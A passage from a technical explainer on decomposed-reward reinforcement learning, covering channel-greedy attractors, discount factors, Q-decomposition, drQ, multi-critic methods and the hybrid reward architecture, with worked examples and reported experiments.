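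An attractor doesn't always trap the agent. The animal in the first section, which loses 4 to the thorns and eats one step later, is at an attractor when it stands at the hedge, because pushing through scores 5 and waiting would score 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. It pushes through only because its only other option is to go home. Laroche and colleagues call such a state an unstable attractor. An agent can also be trapped while moving, if it wanders through a set of attractors and never leaves the set to finish anything.

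*Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) defines an attractor as a set of states that a greedy agent enters and never leaves, and counts the goal itself as one. This section instead defines an attractor by how the agent values staying.

### Progressive channels

One condition that rules out attractors is that every channel is *progressive*, which means that in every state *s* and for every action *a*,

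$$Q_i^{*}(s,a)\;\ge\;\gamma\max_{a'}Q_i^{*}(s,a').$$

For each channel, no action is worse than losing one turn. Summing these inequalities over all the channels shows that every action's summed value is at least that of waiting.

Laroche and colleagues give resource scheduling, with one channel for the progress of each job, as an example where the condition holds, because work on one job only delays the others. They call the condition very restrictive. It fails in navigation, because a step away from a goal wastes two turns, one to take it and one to undo it. It also fails when finishing one task ends the episode with others incomplete, as in the two-goal case.

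A loss channel is progressive only if it never predicts any loss, which would make it useless. Let *m* be the smallest loss the channel predicts for any action in a given state, so that its best value there is −*m*. For the best action, the condition requires −*m* ≥ −γ*m*, which is possible only if *m* = 0. Every other action must then have a loss of 0 as well.

### Reversible moves and a low discount factor

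Laroche and colleagues have another theorem, which suits navigation better. Suppose that moves are deterministic, that for every move there is another that undoes it, and that rewards are never negative. Then no state is an attractor if

$$\gamma\le\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|-1},$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions.

The proof works like a count of votes weighted by what each voter has at stake. Group the channels by their favourite action in the state, and add up the best values within each group. Let *S* be the total for the group with the most at stake and *R* the total for everyone else. If the agent takes the favourite action of the largest group, that group gets its full *S*. The other channels lose at most two turns, since the agent can undo the move and be back where it started, so they keep at least γ²*R*. Waiting would give everyone γ times their best value. Taking the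 action is therefore at least as good as waiting if

$$S+\gamma^2R\;\ge\;\gamma S+\gamma R,$$

which simplifies to *S* ≥ γ*R*. There are at most $|\mathcal{A}|-1$ other groups, none with more at stake than *S*, so *R* is at most $(|\mathcal{A}|-1)S$. The limit on γ follows.

For an agent that can move north, south, east or west, the limit on γ is one third. At any higher γ, an agent with equal goals on all four sides is at an attractor, but it can get stuck there only if it has some way of staying put. If one of the four moves runs into a wall and so serves as waiting, only three useful moves are left, and the limit rises to one half.

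The three-fruit example of Laroche and colleagues has exactly this form. The agent stands with a wall to the south and a fruit worth 1 to the north, east and west, all equally far away. Say that they are two steps away. Each fruit has its own channel, with a best value of γ, because the reward comes on the second step. A step north keeps the northern fruit on schedule and delays the other two by two turns. Bumping into the wall delays all three by one turn:

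$$Q(\text{north})=\gamma+2\gamma^3,\qquad Q(\text{south})=3\gamma^2.$$

Moving south has the higher summed value if 3γ > 1 + 2γ², or equivalently (2γ − 1)(γ − 1) < 0, which holds for every γ between 0.5 and 1. At γ = 0.9, moving south into the wall scores 2.43 and a step north scores about 2.36, so the agent walks into the wall indefinitely. On an open grid it could collect all three fruits in ten steps, for a return of about 1.88.

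Unlike the two goals, the three fruits do not exclude each other. The agent could eat all of them, but the summed values count all three as eaten on the second step, which is impossible.

This example also shows why random moves are a poor fix. Suppose a random move takes the agent one square north, right next to the northern fruit. Eating the fruit scores 1 + 2 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 2.31, because the other two are now further away. Stepping back to the wall scores 3 × 0.9² = 2.43, so the agent leaves the fruit uneaten and returns to where it was stuck.

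### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem as stated requires only that the *total* reward for each action is non-negative, but its proof works only if the reward in every channel is non-negative, which excludes a loss channel.

In one example, an agent can cross a hedge as often as it likes. Each crossing to the far side brings a gain of 10 and a loss of 6, while walking back and waiting on either side bring neither gain nor loss. No action has a negative total reward, and every move can be undone. With only two actions, the theorem's limit on γ is 1, so it seems to permit any discount factor. At γ = 0.9, the gain channel's best plan is to cross on every other step, which is worth 10/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 52.6. The summed value is therefore 52.6 − 6 = 46.6 for crossing and 0.9 × 52.6 ≈ 47.4 for waiting. The agent waits on the near side for ever, although going back and forth would be worth about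 21.

Without attractors, the agent keeps making progress as long as it can, but Laroche and colleagues stress that this doesn't make its behaviour optimal. For example, with two goals worth 10 each and γ = 0.4, waiting scores 8, which is less than 10, so the agent goes to one of them. Suppose it must first choose between walking to that pair of goals, of which it can have only one, and walking to a single goal worth 15. The pair scores 0.4 × 20 = 8 and the single goal scores 0.4 × 15 = 6, so the agent goes to the pair without stalling and gets 10 instead of 15.

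### What a lower discount factor costs

Lowering γ can keep the agent from stalling. In the simplified Pac-Man game of Laroche and colleagues, the agent stalled at γ = 0.9 but not at 0.4. However, a lower γ makes the agent give much less weight to future rewards. The *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ) steps, is a common measure of how far ahead an agent looks. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 1.5 steps at the theorem's limit of one third. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, compared ten discount factors on three grid tasks, and the best had effective horizons of 16 to 512 steps. They also describe an agent that can take 10 now or work towards a jackpot of 200. At γ = 0.4 the jackpot's discounted value is 5.12, so the agent takes the 10.

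The order of gains and losses matters too. In *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) trained agents on discounted rewards and scored them on the undiscounted total over 12 steps. High discount factors did better in a task where the agent had to accept a small loss for a larger gain later, the kind of choice a gain–loss agent has to get right. Low discount factors did better in another task, where far-sighted agents went for a large distant reward first and ran out of time to collect a smaller one nearby.

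A lower discount factor makes learning more fragile. A reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its value at γ = 0.9 but only about 0.01% at γ = 0.4, and Laroche and colleagues found that noise in the rewards then keeps the agent from detecting distant fruit. In a 50-state chain with rewards only at the ends, van Seijen and colleagues found that agents that shared value estimates between neighbouring states failed abruptly below a certain γ, while agents with a separate estimate for each state did well throughout. They made much lower discount factors usable by learning the logarithm of the values, but this does not lengthen the agent's short horizon. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) dismisses lower discount factors as infeasible for tasks with distant goals and sparse rewards.

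Discounting alone can make even a single-channel agent wait for ever. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) describes a row of six positions with the goal at the far end. The five steps to the goal carry penalties of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and staying at the start carries a penalty of 1 per step. At γ = 0.9, the discounted penalty is 10 for staying for ever and about 11.4 for reaching the goal. The agent therefore never leaves the start, although reaching the goal would end its penalties after an undiscounted total of 15. At γ = 0.5 the figures are 2 and about 3.6, so a lower discount factor makes staying look even better relative to reaching the goal.

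When the loss comes before the gain, there may be no discount factor low enough. Give the animal that pays 4 for the thorns and eats a meal of 10 one step later the option of waiting at the hedge. Pushing through scores 10γ − 4 and waiting scores 10γ², so the animal pushes through only if

$$10\gamma(1-\gamma)>4.$$

But γ(1 − γ) is never more than one quarter, so the left side never exceeds 2.5. Lowering γ reduces the overestimate of waiting, but it also reduces the value of the meal. A γ that makes the animal push through exists only if the penalty from the thorns is less than 2.5. If the meal came ten steps after the thorns, the penalty would have to be less than about 0.35.

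## Learning every channel under the arbitrator's choice

A lower discount factor only shrinks the overestimate. To remove it, a designer has to compute each channel's learning target using the next action that the arbitrator picks, instead of the one that is best for that channel. All the channels then predict the results of the same future behaviour, so their values can be summed.

### Q-decomposition

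Russell and Zimdars do this in Q-decomposition, the first section's design, in which the arbitrator picks the action with the largest summed Q-value. After each step, the channels send the arbitrator their Q-values for the next state *s′*, and the arbitrator picks the next action *a′*, occasionally at random so that the agent keeps exploring. Each channel *i* then moves its estimate for the previous action towards $r_i+\gamma Q_i(s',a')$, where $r_i$ is its own reward. This is the Sarsa update with the arbitrator's choice as *a′*, so no channel takes a maximum over its own values.

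At the hedge in the previous section, crossing brings a gain of 10 and a loss of 3, waiting brings neither, and γ is 0.9. Suppose the animal starts with channel-greedy values, so that waiting scores 9 and crossing scores 7, and each update moves the estimate all the way to its target.

| Update | Arbitrator's next action | Gain value of waiting | Loss value of waiting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
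| Start | | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| After wait 1 | Wait | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 |
| After wait 2 | Wait | 7.29 | 0 | 7.29 |
| After wait 3 | Wait | 6.56 | 0 | 6.56 |
| After wait 4 | Cross | 9 | 2.7 | 6.3 |

The gain value falls during the first three waits because each wait leads only to another wait, with no meal. Once waiting scores less than 7, the arbitrator picks crossing as the next action. The next update restores the gain value to 9 but also brings in a loss of 2.7, and the animal then crosses. With channel-greedy targets, the values in the first row would never change.

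This update avoids an error called the "illusion of control", a name that *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) credits to Russell and Zimdars. The channel's control is an illusion because the arbitrator chooses the later actions.

### Why local Sarsa finds the best joint policy

If all the channels use the same learning rate and discount factor, we can add up their updates:

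$$\sum_i Q_i(s,a)\leftarrow\sum_i Q_i(s,a)+\alpha\Big[\sum_i r_i+\gamma\sum_i Q_i(s',a')-\sum_i Q_i(s,a)\Big].$$

This is ordinary Sarsa on the total reward. Given the same initial totals and the same random draws, an agent with several channels and an agent with a single table of Q-values would make the same choices at every step. The known results about Sarsa therefore apply. The agent converges to the optimal policy if it keeps trying every action in every state while its rate of random moves gradually falls to zero. If that rate stays fixed, the agent converges to the best policy that includes the random moves.

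The same addition fails for Q-learning because the channels' summed targets contain $\sum_i\max_{a'}Q_i(s',a')$, which we cannot calculate from the totals alone. No single-table agent therefore behaves the same way. According to *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning*, Russell and Zimdars used a counterexample to show that local Q-learning can produce a suboptimal policy.

A designer can also use Expected Sarsa, which averages over the possible next actions instead of using the one the agent takes. This removes some of the noise from the targets. *Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combines Expected Sarsa with Q-decomposition and stresses that the action probabilities used for averaging must come from the summed Q-values. If each channel used probabilities based on its own Q-values, the channels would again be estimating the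 values of different policies.

In Russell and Zimdars's design, the channels report values instead of recommending actions, which they present as an advantage. Recommendations can end in ties, as in the first section, and they can also miss the best action when no channel ranks it first. Suppose the hedge has a gap a little further along. Pushing through the thorns has a gain value of 9 and a loss value of 4, using the gap has 8 and 1, and going home has 0 and 0. The gain channel would recommend pushing through and the loss channel would recommend going home. Neither would recommend the gap, although its gain minus loss is 7, compared with 5 for pushing through and 0 for going home.

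Russell and Zimdars illustrated their results in two domains that require several behaviours to work together, racing and scheduling according to Laroche and colleagues. In the same year, Sprague and Ballard introduced GM-Sarsa(0) in *Multiple-Goal Reinforcement Learning with Modular Sarsa(0)* (2003). GM stands for "greatest mass", the rule of picking the action with the largest sum. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) describes GM-Sarsa as equivalent to Russell and Zimdars's method and lists its later uses in scheduling eye movements, controlling robots, planning maintenance in the petroleum industry and directing interactive stories.

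### An off-policy version

Sarsa's values include the effects of the agent's random moves. This is useful if the random moves will continue, as for the agent beside the cliff in the first section. But designers usually switch exploration off after training, and the channels' values then describe a policy the agent no longer follows. Juozapaitis and colleagues wanted to use the values to explain an agent's choices, and they point out that exploring less does not solve the problem. An explanation compares the chosen action with a rejected one, and the agent has to try rejected actions to learn their values.

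Their solution is *decomposed reward Q-learning*, or drQ, which they adapted from an algorithm by Kok and Vlassis for teams of cooperating agents. After each step it finds the jointly greedy action in the next state,

$$a^{+}=\arg\max_{a'}\sum_i Q_i(s',a'),$$

and moves every channel towards $r_i+\gamma Q_i(s',a^{+})$, whatever the agent really does next.

To compare the three kinds of target, suppose the animal at the hedge has the correct values for the best policy: a gain of 10 and a loss of 3 for crossing, and a gain of 9 and a loss of 2.7 for waiting. It waits once, and then a random move makes it wait again. The targets for the first wait are as follows.

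| Method | Next action in the target | Gain target | Loss target | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel-greedy Q-learning | Cross for gains, wait for losses | 9 | 2.43 | 6.57 |
| Decomposed Sarsa | Wait, the action taken | 8.1 | 2.43 | 5.67 |
| Decomposed reward Q-learning | Cross, the action with the best sum | 9 | 2.7 | 6.3 |

Only drQ leaves the correct values unchanged. Sarsa rarely uses the low target, because the animal usually crosses. If the animal waits at random one time in 20, Sarsa's gain and loss values for waiting average about 8.95 and 2.69, which is close to correct. The channel-greedy error does not average out, because the loss channel always uses its lowest value. After three full updates, the loss channel's value for waiting is 1.97, waiting scores 7.03, and the animal stops crossing.

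### Why every channel converges

Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that each drQ channel converges to its own part of the optimal policy's value under the usual conditions for tabular Q-learning. The agent must update every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates must shrink, but not so fast that learning stops early.

The proof begins with the total. Since $a^{+}$ is the action with the largest sum,

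$$\sum_i Q_i(s',a^{+})=\max_{a'}\sum_i Q_i(s',a').$$

Adding the channels' updates therefore gives ordinary Q-learning on the total reward, and the summed values converge to $Q^{*}$. Laroche and colleagues use the same identity to show that the summed values satisfy the Bellman equation for the optimal policy under empathic planning, which also follows the arbitrator's greedy choice. That equation has only one solution, so the sum equals $Q^{*}$.

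Once the total is accurate enough, the jointly greedy action stops changing. At the hedge, crossing is worth 7 and waiting is worth 6.3. When both totals are within 0.35 of these values, crossing must rank first, and it stays first.

After that, every channel is learning the value of one fixed policy, $\pi^{*}$. Its expected target is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_i+\gamma Q_i(s',\pi^{*}(s'))\big].$$

If two sets of estimates for a channel differ by at most *d* in any state, their targets differ by at most γ*d*. This makes the update a *contraction*, so repeated updates shrink the effect of early errors and the channel converges to its value under $\pi^{*}$. Juozapaitis and colleagues explain that the standard proof does not work for the separate channels from the start because their updates do not seem to form a contraction while the greedy action is still changing. They do form one after a finite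 number of updates.

The animal's four waits follow this order, although it was using Sarsa. The total fell steadily from 9 to 6.3, but the gain value fell to 6.56 and then returned to 9 after the arbitrator's choice had changed. A designer who inspects the channels during training may therefore find their values noticeably inaccurate even when the total is nearly right.

The argument assumes that each state has a single best action. Suppose two final actions tie, one with a gain of 10 and a loss of 5 and the other with a gain of 5 and no loss. Small errors in the estimates can keep changing which one ranks first. One step earlier, with γ = 0.9, the gain value may move back and forth between 9 and 4.5 and the loss value between 4.5 and 0, while their difference stays at 4.5. The agent acts equally well either way, but an explanation based on its channels would keep changing.

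*Orchestrated Value Mapping* gives a convergence proof for a broad class of algorithms that includes Q-decomposition. One of these algorithms, logarithmic Q-learning, splits rewards into gains and losses because logarithms are defined only for positive numbers. Both channels learn from the action with the highest gain value minus loss value. The paper maintains, however, that a channel's value cannot be interpreted by itself, for example as the expected return from that channel's rewards. This conflicts with the theorem of Juozapaitis and colleagues. The paper is right that a channel's value is not the best return the channel could get, and while the policy is still changing, the value may not match any policy's return. But once the policy has settled, the value converges to the gains or losses that the agent can expect under that policy.

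Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions*, extend the method from learning average returns to learning how likely each combination of returns is. Their agent could therefore represent the earlier coin toss in which a gain of 10 and a loss of 10 always come together. It chooses the next action with the largest expected sum, and they prove that the expected total converges to the optimal value. On Atari games it outperformed an agent with channel-greedy targets, but the two also differed in whether they learned distributions, so the targets may not explain the better result.

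### An agent that walks into a wall beside the treasure

Juozapaitis and colleagues tested all three methods in two tasks. One of them, CliffWorld, is a small grid with cliffs, gold bars, a monster and two treasures. A gold bar is worth 10, a cliff −10, and the treasures 1 and 15. The monster is worth −20 in the text but −2 in a figure caption. The episode ends when the agent reaches a cliff, the monster or a treasure. The best policy goes around and along a row of cliffs to the larger treasure.

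Each kind of reward had its own channel, a linear network that received only the agent's position. The network had one adjustable number for each position and action, so it worked much like a table. The grid was small enough for the researchers to calculate any policy's exact channel values and compare them with the learned ones. In results averaged over five runs, drQ and decomposed Sarsa both learned the optimal policy, and their final channel values had almost no error. The channel-greedy agent did not learn the optimal policy, and its values remained far from the true values of its own behaviour.

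This agent got stuck in the cell directly below the treasure. It should have moved up, but it kept moving right into a wall until the episode ended. The treasure channel's values were similar to those of the other agents, but the gold channel added a reward for each of the three actions that did not end the episode. Moving up would end the episode with only the treasure. After any other move, the gold channel's value still included gold to be collected later, and the treasure channel's value still included the treasure.

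With the researchers' discount factor of 0.99, even very distant gold is enough to cause this. Moving up scores 15. Hitting the wall delays the treasure by one turn and scores 0.99 × 15 = 14.85, plus the gold channel's estimate. The agent therefore hits the wall if that estimate is more than 0.15, and a single bar is worth that much even 400 steps away. The agent does not set off for the gold either. Compared with hitting the wall, a step towards a single bar would bring the gold one turn closer, which raises the score by at most 0.1, but it would also put the treasure one turn further away, which lowers the score by about 0.15.

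The agent would hit the wall under either monster penalty, because the monster channel's best plan is to avoid the monster, which is worth 0 in both cases.

The experiment is strong evidence against channel-greedy targets, but it gives little reason to prefer drQ to decomposed Sarsa, which did about equally well. The main argument for drQ is the one about exploration.

### A lander that prefers to crash

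The other task was Lunar Lander, a standard test in which the agent fires a main engine, a left engine, a right engine or none. The reward is 100 for a safe landing and −100 for a crash. The agent also receives penalties for using main-engine and side-engine fuel, and four *shaping rewards*, added to guide learning, for the lander's angle, leg contact, distance from the pad and speed. Each channel was a neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units.

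The drQ and Sarsa agents learned to land safely and consistently. The channel-greedy agent got steadily worse during training and crashed, either by toppling over or by flying out of the frame. The researchers compared its values for firing the main engine and doing nothing, and found that it valued doing nothing more highly because this avoided penalties for fuel, speed and instability.

With channel-greedy targets, doing nothing can seem to avoid both the crash and the fuel use. The crash channel can compute the value of doing nothing as if the agent will fire its engines in time, while the fuel channel computes it as if the agent will never fire them again.

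Learning the channels separately also exposed two problems that a single value would have hidden. In the channel-greedy agent, some channels that could only receive penalties predicted large positive returns. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to Adam, a common training algorithm, which produced small positive values early on. The agent then used these values in later targets, and the error grew. MacGlashan and colleagues saw a milder version in an agent whose channels all followed the same policy. Once it had learned to land, its predictions for the crash penalty wavered around zero and were sometimes positive. They added a constraint to keep those predictions negative, which didn't improve learning but made the values easier to interpret. A gain–loss agent could use a similar constraint, since neither channel should predict an amount below zero.

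The other problem was that the successful agents relied heavily on shaping rewards, which the designers had added only as guidance. To explain a choice, Juozapaitis and colleagues look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all of the action's disadvantages. Near the landing pad, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most, these advantages came mainly from the shaping rewards for speed and distance. MacGlashan and colleagues instead estimated how much the agent's action would change if one channel were removed, and found that the shaping rewards for position, angle and speed kept a large influence throughout training.

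### One actor and several critics

In the methods so far, the policy is to take the action with the largest sum. *Actor–critic* methods store the policy in its own network, called the actor, and train another network, the critic, to predict that policy's returns. They suit robots because a motor can turn with any force within a range, so there is no short list of actions to compare.

A designer can give each reward its own critic and keep additivity without a special rule for the next action, because all the critics evaluate the same actor and that actor supplies the next action in every target. MacGlashan and colleagues use this to convert existing algorithms. The critic gets one output for each reward component, and each output learns from its own component with the algorithm's usual update. The algorithm sums the outputs before it improves the actor.

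MacGlashan and colleagues applied the recipe to soft actor–critic, an algorithm that also rewards the actor for varying its actions, and they treated this bonus as another channel. To guard against overestimates, soft actor–critic trains two critics and uses the lower of their predictions. Doing this separately for each channel can produce a total lower than either critic's. Suppose one critic predicts a gain of 9 and a loss of 4, and the other predicts 8 and 2. Their totals are 5 and 6, but combining the lower gain with the larger loss gives 8 − 4 = 4. This error is the opposite of the one in channel-greedy learning, since a sum of minima is at most the minimum of the sums. The researchers instead use every prediction from the critic with the lower total, here 9 and 4.

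Updates for different channels can pull the shared network's weights in conflicting directions, so their other change was a method that adjusts each update to help the channel doing worst. With both changes, the agent did slightly better than the original across the eight tasks, although its scores varied more.

Consistent values do not guarantee that an agent explores enough. In one of the tasks, a two-legged robot received rewards for moving forward and a penalty for falling. Early in training it often fell and seldom made progress, so the penalty dominated its choices and it learned to stand still. The values were additive, but the agent had too little experience of walking. MacGlashan and colleagues started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and raised it to 1 during training, and the robot made more progress early on.

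Robotics researchers now often use several critics. In *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave each reward component its own branch of the value network. They describe the design as a descendant of the hybrid reward architecture. The original architecture's channels were greedy, but these branches all evaluate the single policy being trained. The researchers use each branch to calculate an *advantage*, the amount by which the return after an action exceeds the branch's prediction for the state. Returns and predictions both add across channels, so the advantages do too.

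Their method also used a language model to choose rules for changing the channels' weights during training and to design an extra reward. Across six simulated robot tasks, the full method scored on average about 6.5% higher than a standard single-critic algorithm. Without the extra reward, the average improvement was about 4.3%. An older method with separate branches and a fixed rule for the weights scored only about 1% higher on average than the single critic, and did worse on two tasks. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the weights and the extra reward, not from the separate critics alone.

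Other robot designs group the rewards more coarsely. *PUMA* (2026), a system for four-legged robots that climb and jump over obstacles, has separate critics for the task, foot placement, and penalties that keep the movement smooth. *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025) separates walking, arm movement, and timing of foot contacts. *APEX* (2025) separates completing a task from imitating a reference movement. One reason for the separation is that some rewards arrive at every time step and others only rarely, which makes their sum hard for a single critic to predict.

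The last two designs normalise each group's advantages before adding them, typically by dividing them by how much they vary. The critics still predict returns under one shared policy, but the actor no longer maximises the original total. If the gain advantages typically vary by 10 and the loss advantages by 1, a loss of 1 counts as much as a gain of 10. This ratio also changes as the policy changes.

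### When a channel sees only part of the state

The guarantees for Q-decomposition, drQ and empathic planning require every channel to receive the full state, or enough of it to predict the arbitrator's choice. A channel that receives less can learn from the arbitrator's past choices, but its estimates average over situations in which the arbitrator chose differently.

Suppose food worth 10 lies behind the hedge on half of all days. In the field, the animal can eat berries worth 7 or approach the hedge. At the hedge, it can cross, with a loss of 3, or go home. The gain channel receives information about whether there is food, but the loss channel receives only the animal's location. At the hedge, the arbitrator chooses to cross on days with food and to go home on days without. With γ = 0.9, approaching on a day with food is really worth 0.9 × (10 − 3) = 6.3, so the animal should always eat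 the berries.

The loss channel has only one value for approaching. If the animal has approached equally often on both kinds of day, this value is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35. On a day with food, approaching scores 9 − 1.35 = 7.65, more than the 7 for the berries, so the animal begins to approach on those days. Now nearly every visit to the hedge ends in a crossing, and the loss value rises towards 2.7. Once it passes 2, approaching scores less than the berries and the animal goes back to them. It then visits the hedge only when it explores, equally often on both kinds of day, and the loss value falls again. The animal never settles on the berries, although every update uses the arbitrator's real choice.

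Laroche and colleagues identify the general problem that each channel has to replace the arbitrator's choice with an estimate based on its own part of the state, and these estimates may differ between channels. The sum of the channels' targets then no longer contains the maximum of the summed values, so the proof of optimality fails and learning is not guaranteed to converge. Laroche and colleagues never saw it fail to converge in their experiments, and their empathic agent played a simplified Pac-Man game nearly optimally even though its channels received only part of the state.

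The restriction matters because smaller states are a major reason for using several channels. Simpkins and Isbell describe a rabbit that looks for food and avoids a wolf. As in Singh and Cohn's predator problem, each channel needs only one twenty-fifth as many states as the full task. But the wolf channel receives no information about the food, so it cannot predict which way the rabbit will run next. Simpkins and Isbell write that channels trained by Sarsa converge to the best joint policy if their reward scales are comparable. That follows from the theorem only if the channels receive the full state, and theirs do not. Sprague and Ballard more accurately call their own results "approximate solutions". An approximate solution may still be the better choice when time is short. According to Simpkins and Isbell, Sprague and Ballard's method had already outperformed a single learner on this kind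 of problem.

Russell and Zimdars say that smaller state and action spaces are sometimes enough for the channels. One example is a channel whose reward depends only on things that the agent's later choices cannot affect. Its value is the same under every policy, so learning it does not require predicting the arbitrator's choices. A loss channel rarely meets this condition, because the agent can avoid most losses worth learning about. If the loss channel's state has to cover everything that influences the arbitrator, including the food, its table is as large as a single learner's, and the agent needs a second table of the same size for its gains.

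## Hybrid reward architectures and what they give up

In the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), each channel can use just a small part of the state because it does not predict the arbitrator's choices. Van Seijen and colleagues, who introduced HRA in 2017, accepted that the agent would generally not behave optimally because they wanted values that a network could learn quickly.

### Two training targets

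The Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) is a neural network with several outputs, called *heads*. Each head estimates the value of one component of the reward, and the arbitrator acts on the sum of these estimates.

In the basic version, head *k* uses the Q-learning target $r_k+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_k(s',a')$, so the heads learn channel-greedy values. van Seijen and colleagues call a training target *consistent* if acting greedily on it gives an optimal policy, and *semi-consistent* if it gives a good but not optimal policy. They state that the sum of channel-greedy values is generally not consistent. They set no threshold for "good", so only an experiment can show whether a target is semi-consistent in a given task.

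Their second target replaces the maximum with a plain average over the actions:

$$r_k+\frac{\gamma}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a'}Q_k(s',a').$$

Every head now evaluates the uniformly random policy, which picks each action with equal probability. Because the heads share this policy, their sum is exactly its Q-value for the total reward. A random policy also ignores the state, so a head for one fruit can predict the probability of each later move without information about where the other fruits are. But the sum gives the value of an action only for an agent that moves at random from the next step on, which the real agent doesn't do.

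### Why a simpler target can be easier to learn

Suppose an agent has to collect five fruits from a grid. It can visit them in 120 different orders. If the distances between successive stops are $d_1, d_2, \dots, d_5$, the return for one order is

$$\gamma^{d_1}+\gamma^{d_1+d_2}+\dots+\gamma^{d_1+\dots+d_5},$$

up to a constant factor, and the optimal value is the largest of the 120 results. Moving a single fruit can change the best order, and with it every term. The sum of the channel-greedy values is $\sum_i\gamma^{D_i}$, where $D_i$ is the distance from the agent to fruit *i*. It needs five distances and no search, although it overestimates the return.

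Laroche and colleagues tested whether the simpler function is easier for a network to learn. They used a 5 × 5 grid with five fruits and gave each network the correct target values for 1,000 random states, out of more than a million, so the networks did not have to learn by trial and error. The agent then moved to whichever neighbouring cell had the highest predicted value.

With exact values, agents that used either the optimal return or the length of the shortest tour did far better than one that used the channel-greedy sum. But when networks had to learn these targets from 1,000 examples, the shortest tour was the hardest, followed by the optimal return, and the channel-greedy sum was the easiest. The sum was easier even for a network with a single output, and giving each fruit its own output sped up training further. However, performance tended to fall sharply when γ was close to 1, because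 of attractors.

### One step better than random

Acting greedily on the random policy's values guarantees only that the agent does no worse than the random policy. This is *policy improvement*. Taking the best first action and then acting randomly is at least as good as acting randomly throughout, and the same argument applies at every later step.

Laroche and colleagues mention that such an agent would avoid a bridge. Suppose an agent on a bridge needs *n* more steps to reach a meal worth 10. At each step it can walk forward or step off the edge, which brings a loss of 10 and ends the episode. There is no discounting. A random walker gets across with probability $1/2^n$, so stepping onto the bridge has a gain value of $10/2^n$ and a loss value of $10(1-1/2^n)$. For *n* = 2 these are 2.5 and 7.5. The difference is −5, so the agent goes home instead, which has a value of 0.

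Yet this agent would never fall, because walking forward has a higher value than stepping off at every point on the bridge. It would get across and earn 10. Channel-greedy values would be exactly right here, with a gain of 10 and a loss of 0, because walking straight across is the best policy for both channels.

The random-policy target prevents one kind of stalling. An agent that waits forever and gets nothing has a return of 0, which by policy improvement must be at least as high as the random policy's value in the state where it waits. If there are gains within reach and no losses, the random policy's value is positive, so the agent cannot wait forever. With a loss channel, the random policy's value can be negative, and then this argument no longer rules out waiting forever.

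Random-policy values are surprisingly useful in practice. van Seijen and colleagues found them semi-consistent in many navigation tasks. This makes sense when there is little danger, since even a random walker reaches a fruit sooner if it starts closer to it. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) calculated exact values for 155 benchmark tasks without randomness, including 67 based on Atari games. Acting greedily on the random policy's values was optimal in 104 of them. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, found an optimal policy within 5 million steps in 95 of the tasks, and acting greedily on the random policy's values was also optimal in 80 of those 95.

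The share may be lower for full-length games, because Laidlaw and colleagues used only tasks small enough for a computer to list every state, and shortened some of them to fit. In a follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), the same rule came within 5% of the best return in more than half of the tasks, even when the environment sometimes randomly repeated the agent's previous action.

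*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves that the rule is optimal for one class of tasks. In these tasks, every action leads to its own separate branch, nothing depends on chance, and the only reward is a fixed amount for success at the end. An action's random-policy value is then the reward times the probability that random behaviour will succeed after that action, which is positive exactly when success is still possible. An agent that always takes the action with the highest value therefore never enters a branch where success is impossible while another branch still allows it, so it succeeds whenever success is possible.

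This proof fails when there are losses. On the bridge, the gain value of 2.5 correctly shows that the agent can still reach the meal, but subtracting the loss value of 7.5 makes the total negative. The proof also fails when gains differ in size. A branch that offers a choice between 10 and 0 has a random-policy value of 5, so the agent would prefer a certain 6 even though it could choose the 10.

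### Collecting five fruits

In the first test of HRA, an agent had to collect fruit as quickly as possible on a 10 × 10 grid. At the start of each episode, five of ten possible places each received a fruit worth a reward of 1. The episode ended when the agent had eaten all five or after 300 steps. Van Seijen and colleagues gave HRA ten heads, one for each place, and compared it with DQN, a standard agent that combines Q-learning with a neural network.

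Both agents had the same network and learned from random movements. DQN learned only from the error in the summed output, while HRA learned from the error in each head. The researchers tried the optimal and the random-policy target with both agents, and tuned the learning rate and discount factor for each method. HRA did clearly better, and it did best with the random-policy target, while DQN did best with the optimal one.

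With the random-policy target, values add exactly across heads, so HRA's heads sum to the same function that DQN has to learn. HRA still beat both versions of DQN, including the one trained on this target. A simpler total cannot explain its advantage over that version, so the separate feedback to each head must have helped.

The researchers then added knowledge about the task. When each head received only the agent's position and the presence of its own fruit, HRA improved, but DQN got worse with the same network structure. Marking the states that end each head's part of the task brought another large improvement, partly because each head then became an exact table. Finally, the researchers trained the heads to reach all ten places even when some had no fruit, so every episode trained every head. But the task contains no losses, so it does not test the main weakness of random-policy values.

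### Ms. Pac-Man

The second test was the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets in a maze and loses a life if any of the four ghosts chasing her touches her. After eating a power pellet, she can briefly eat the ghosts for extra points. Van Seijen and colleagues scored HRA from the game's usual start and from random moments in games a human had played.

| Player | Usual start | Random start |
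|---|---|---|
| HRA | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier learning agent | 6,673 | 2,251 |
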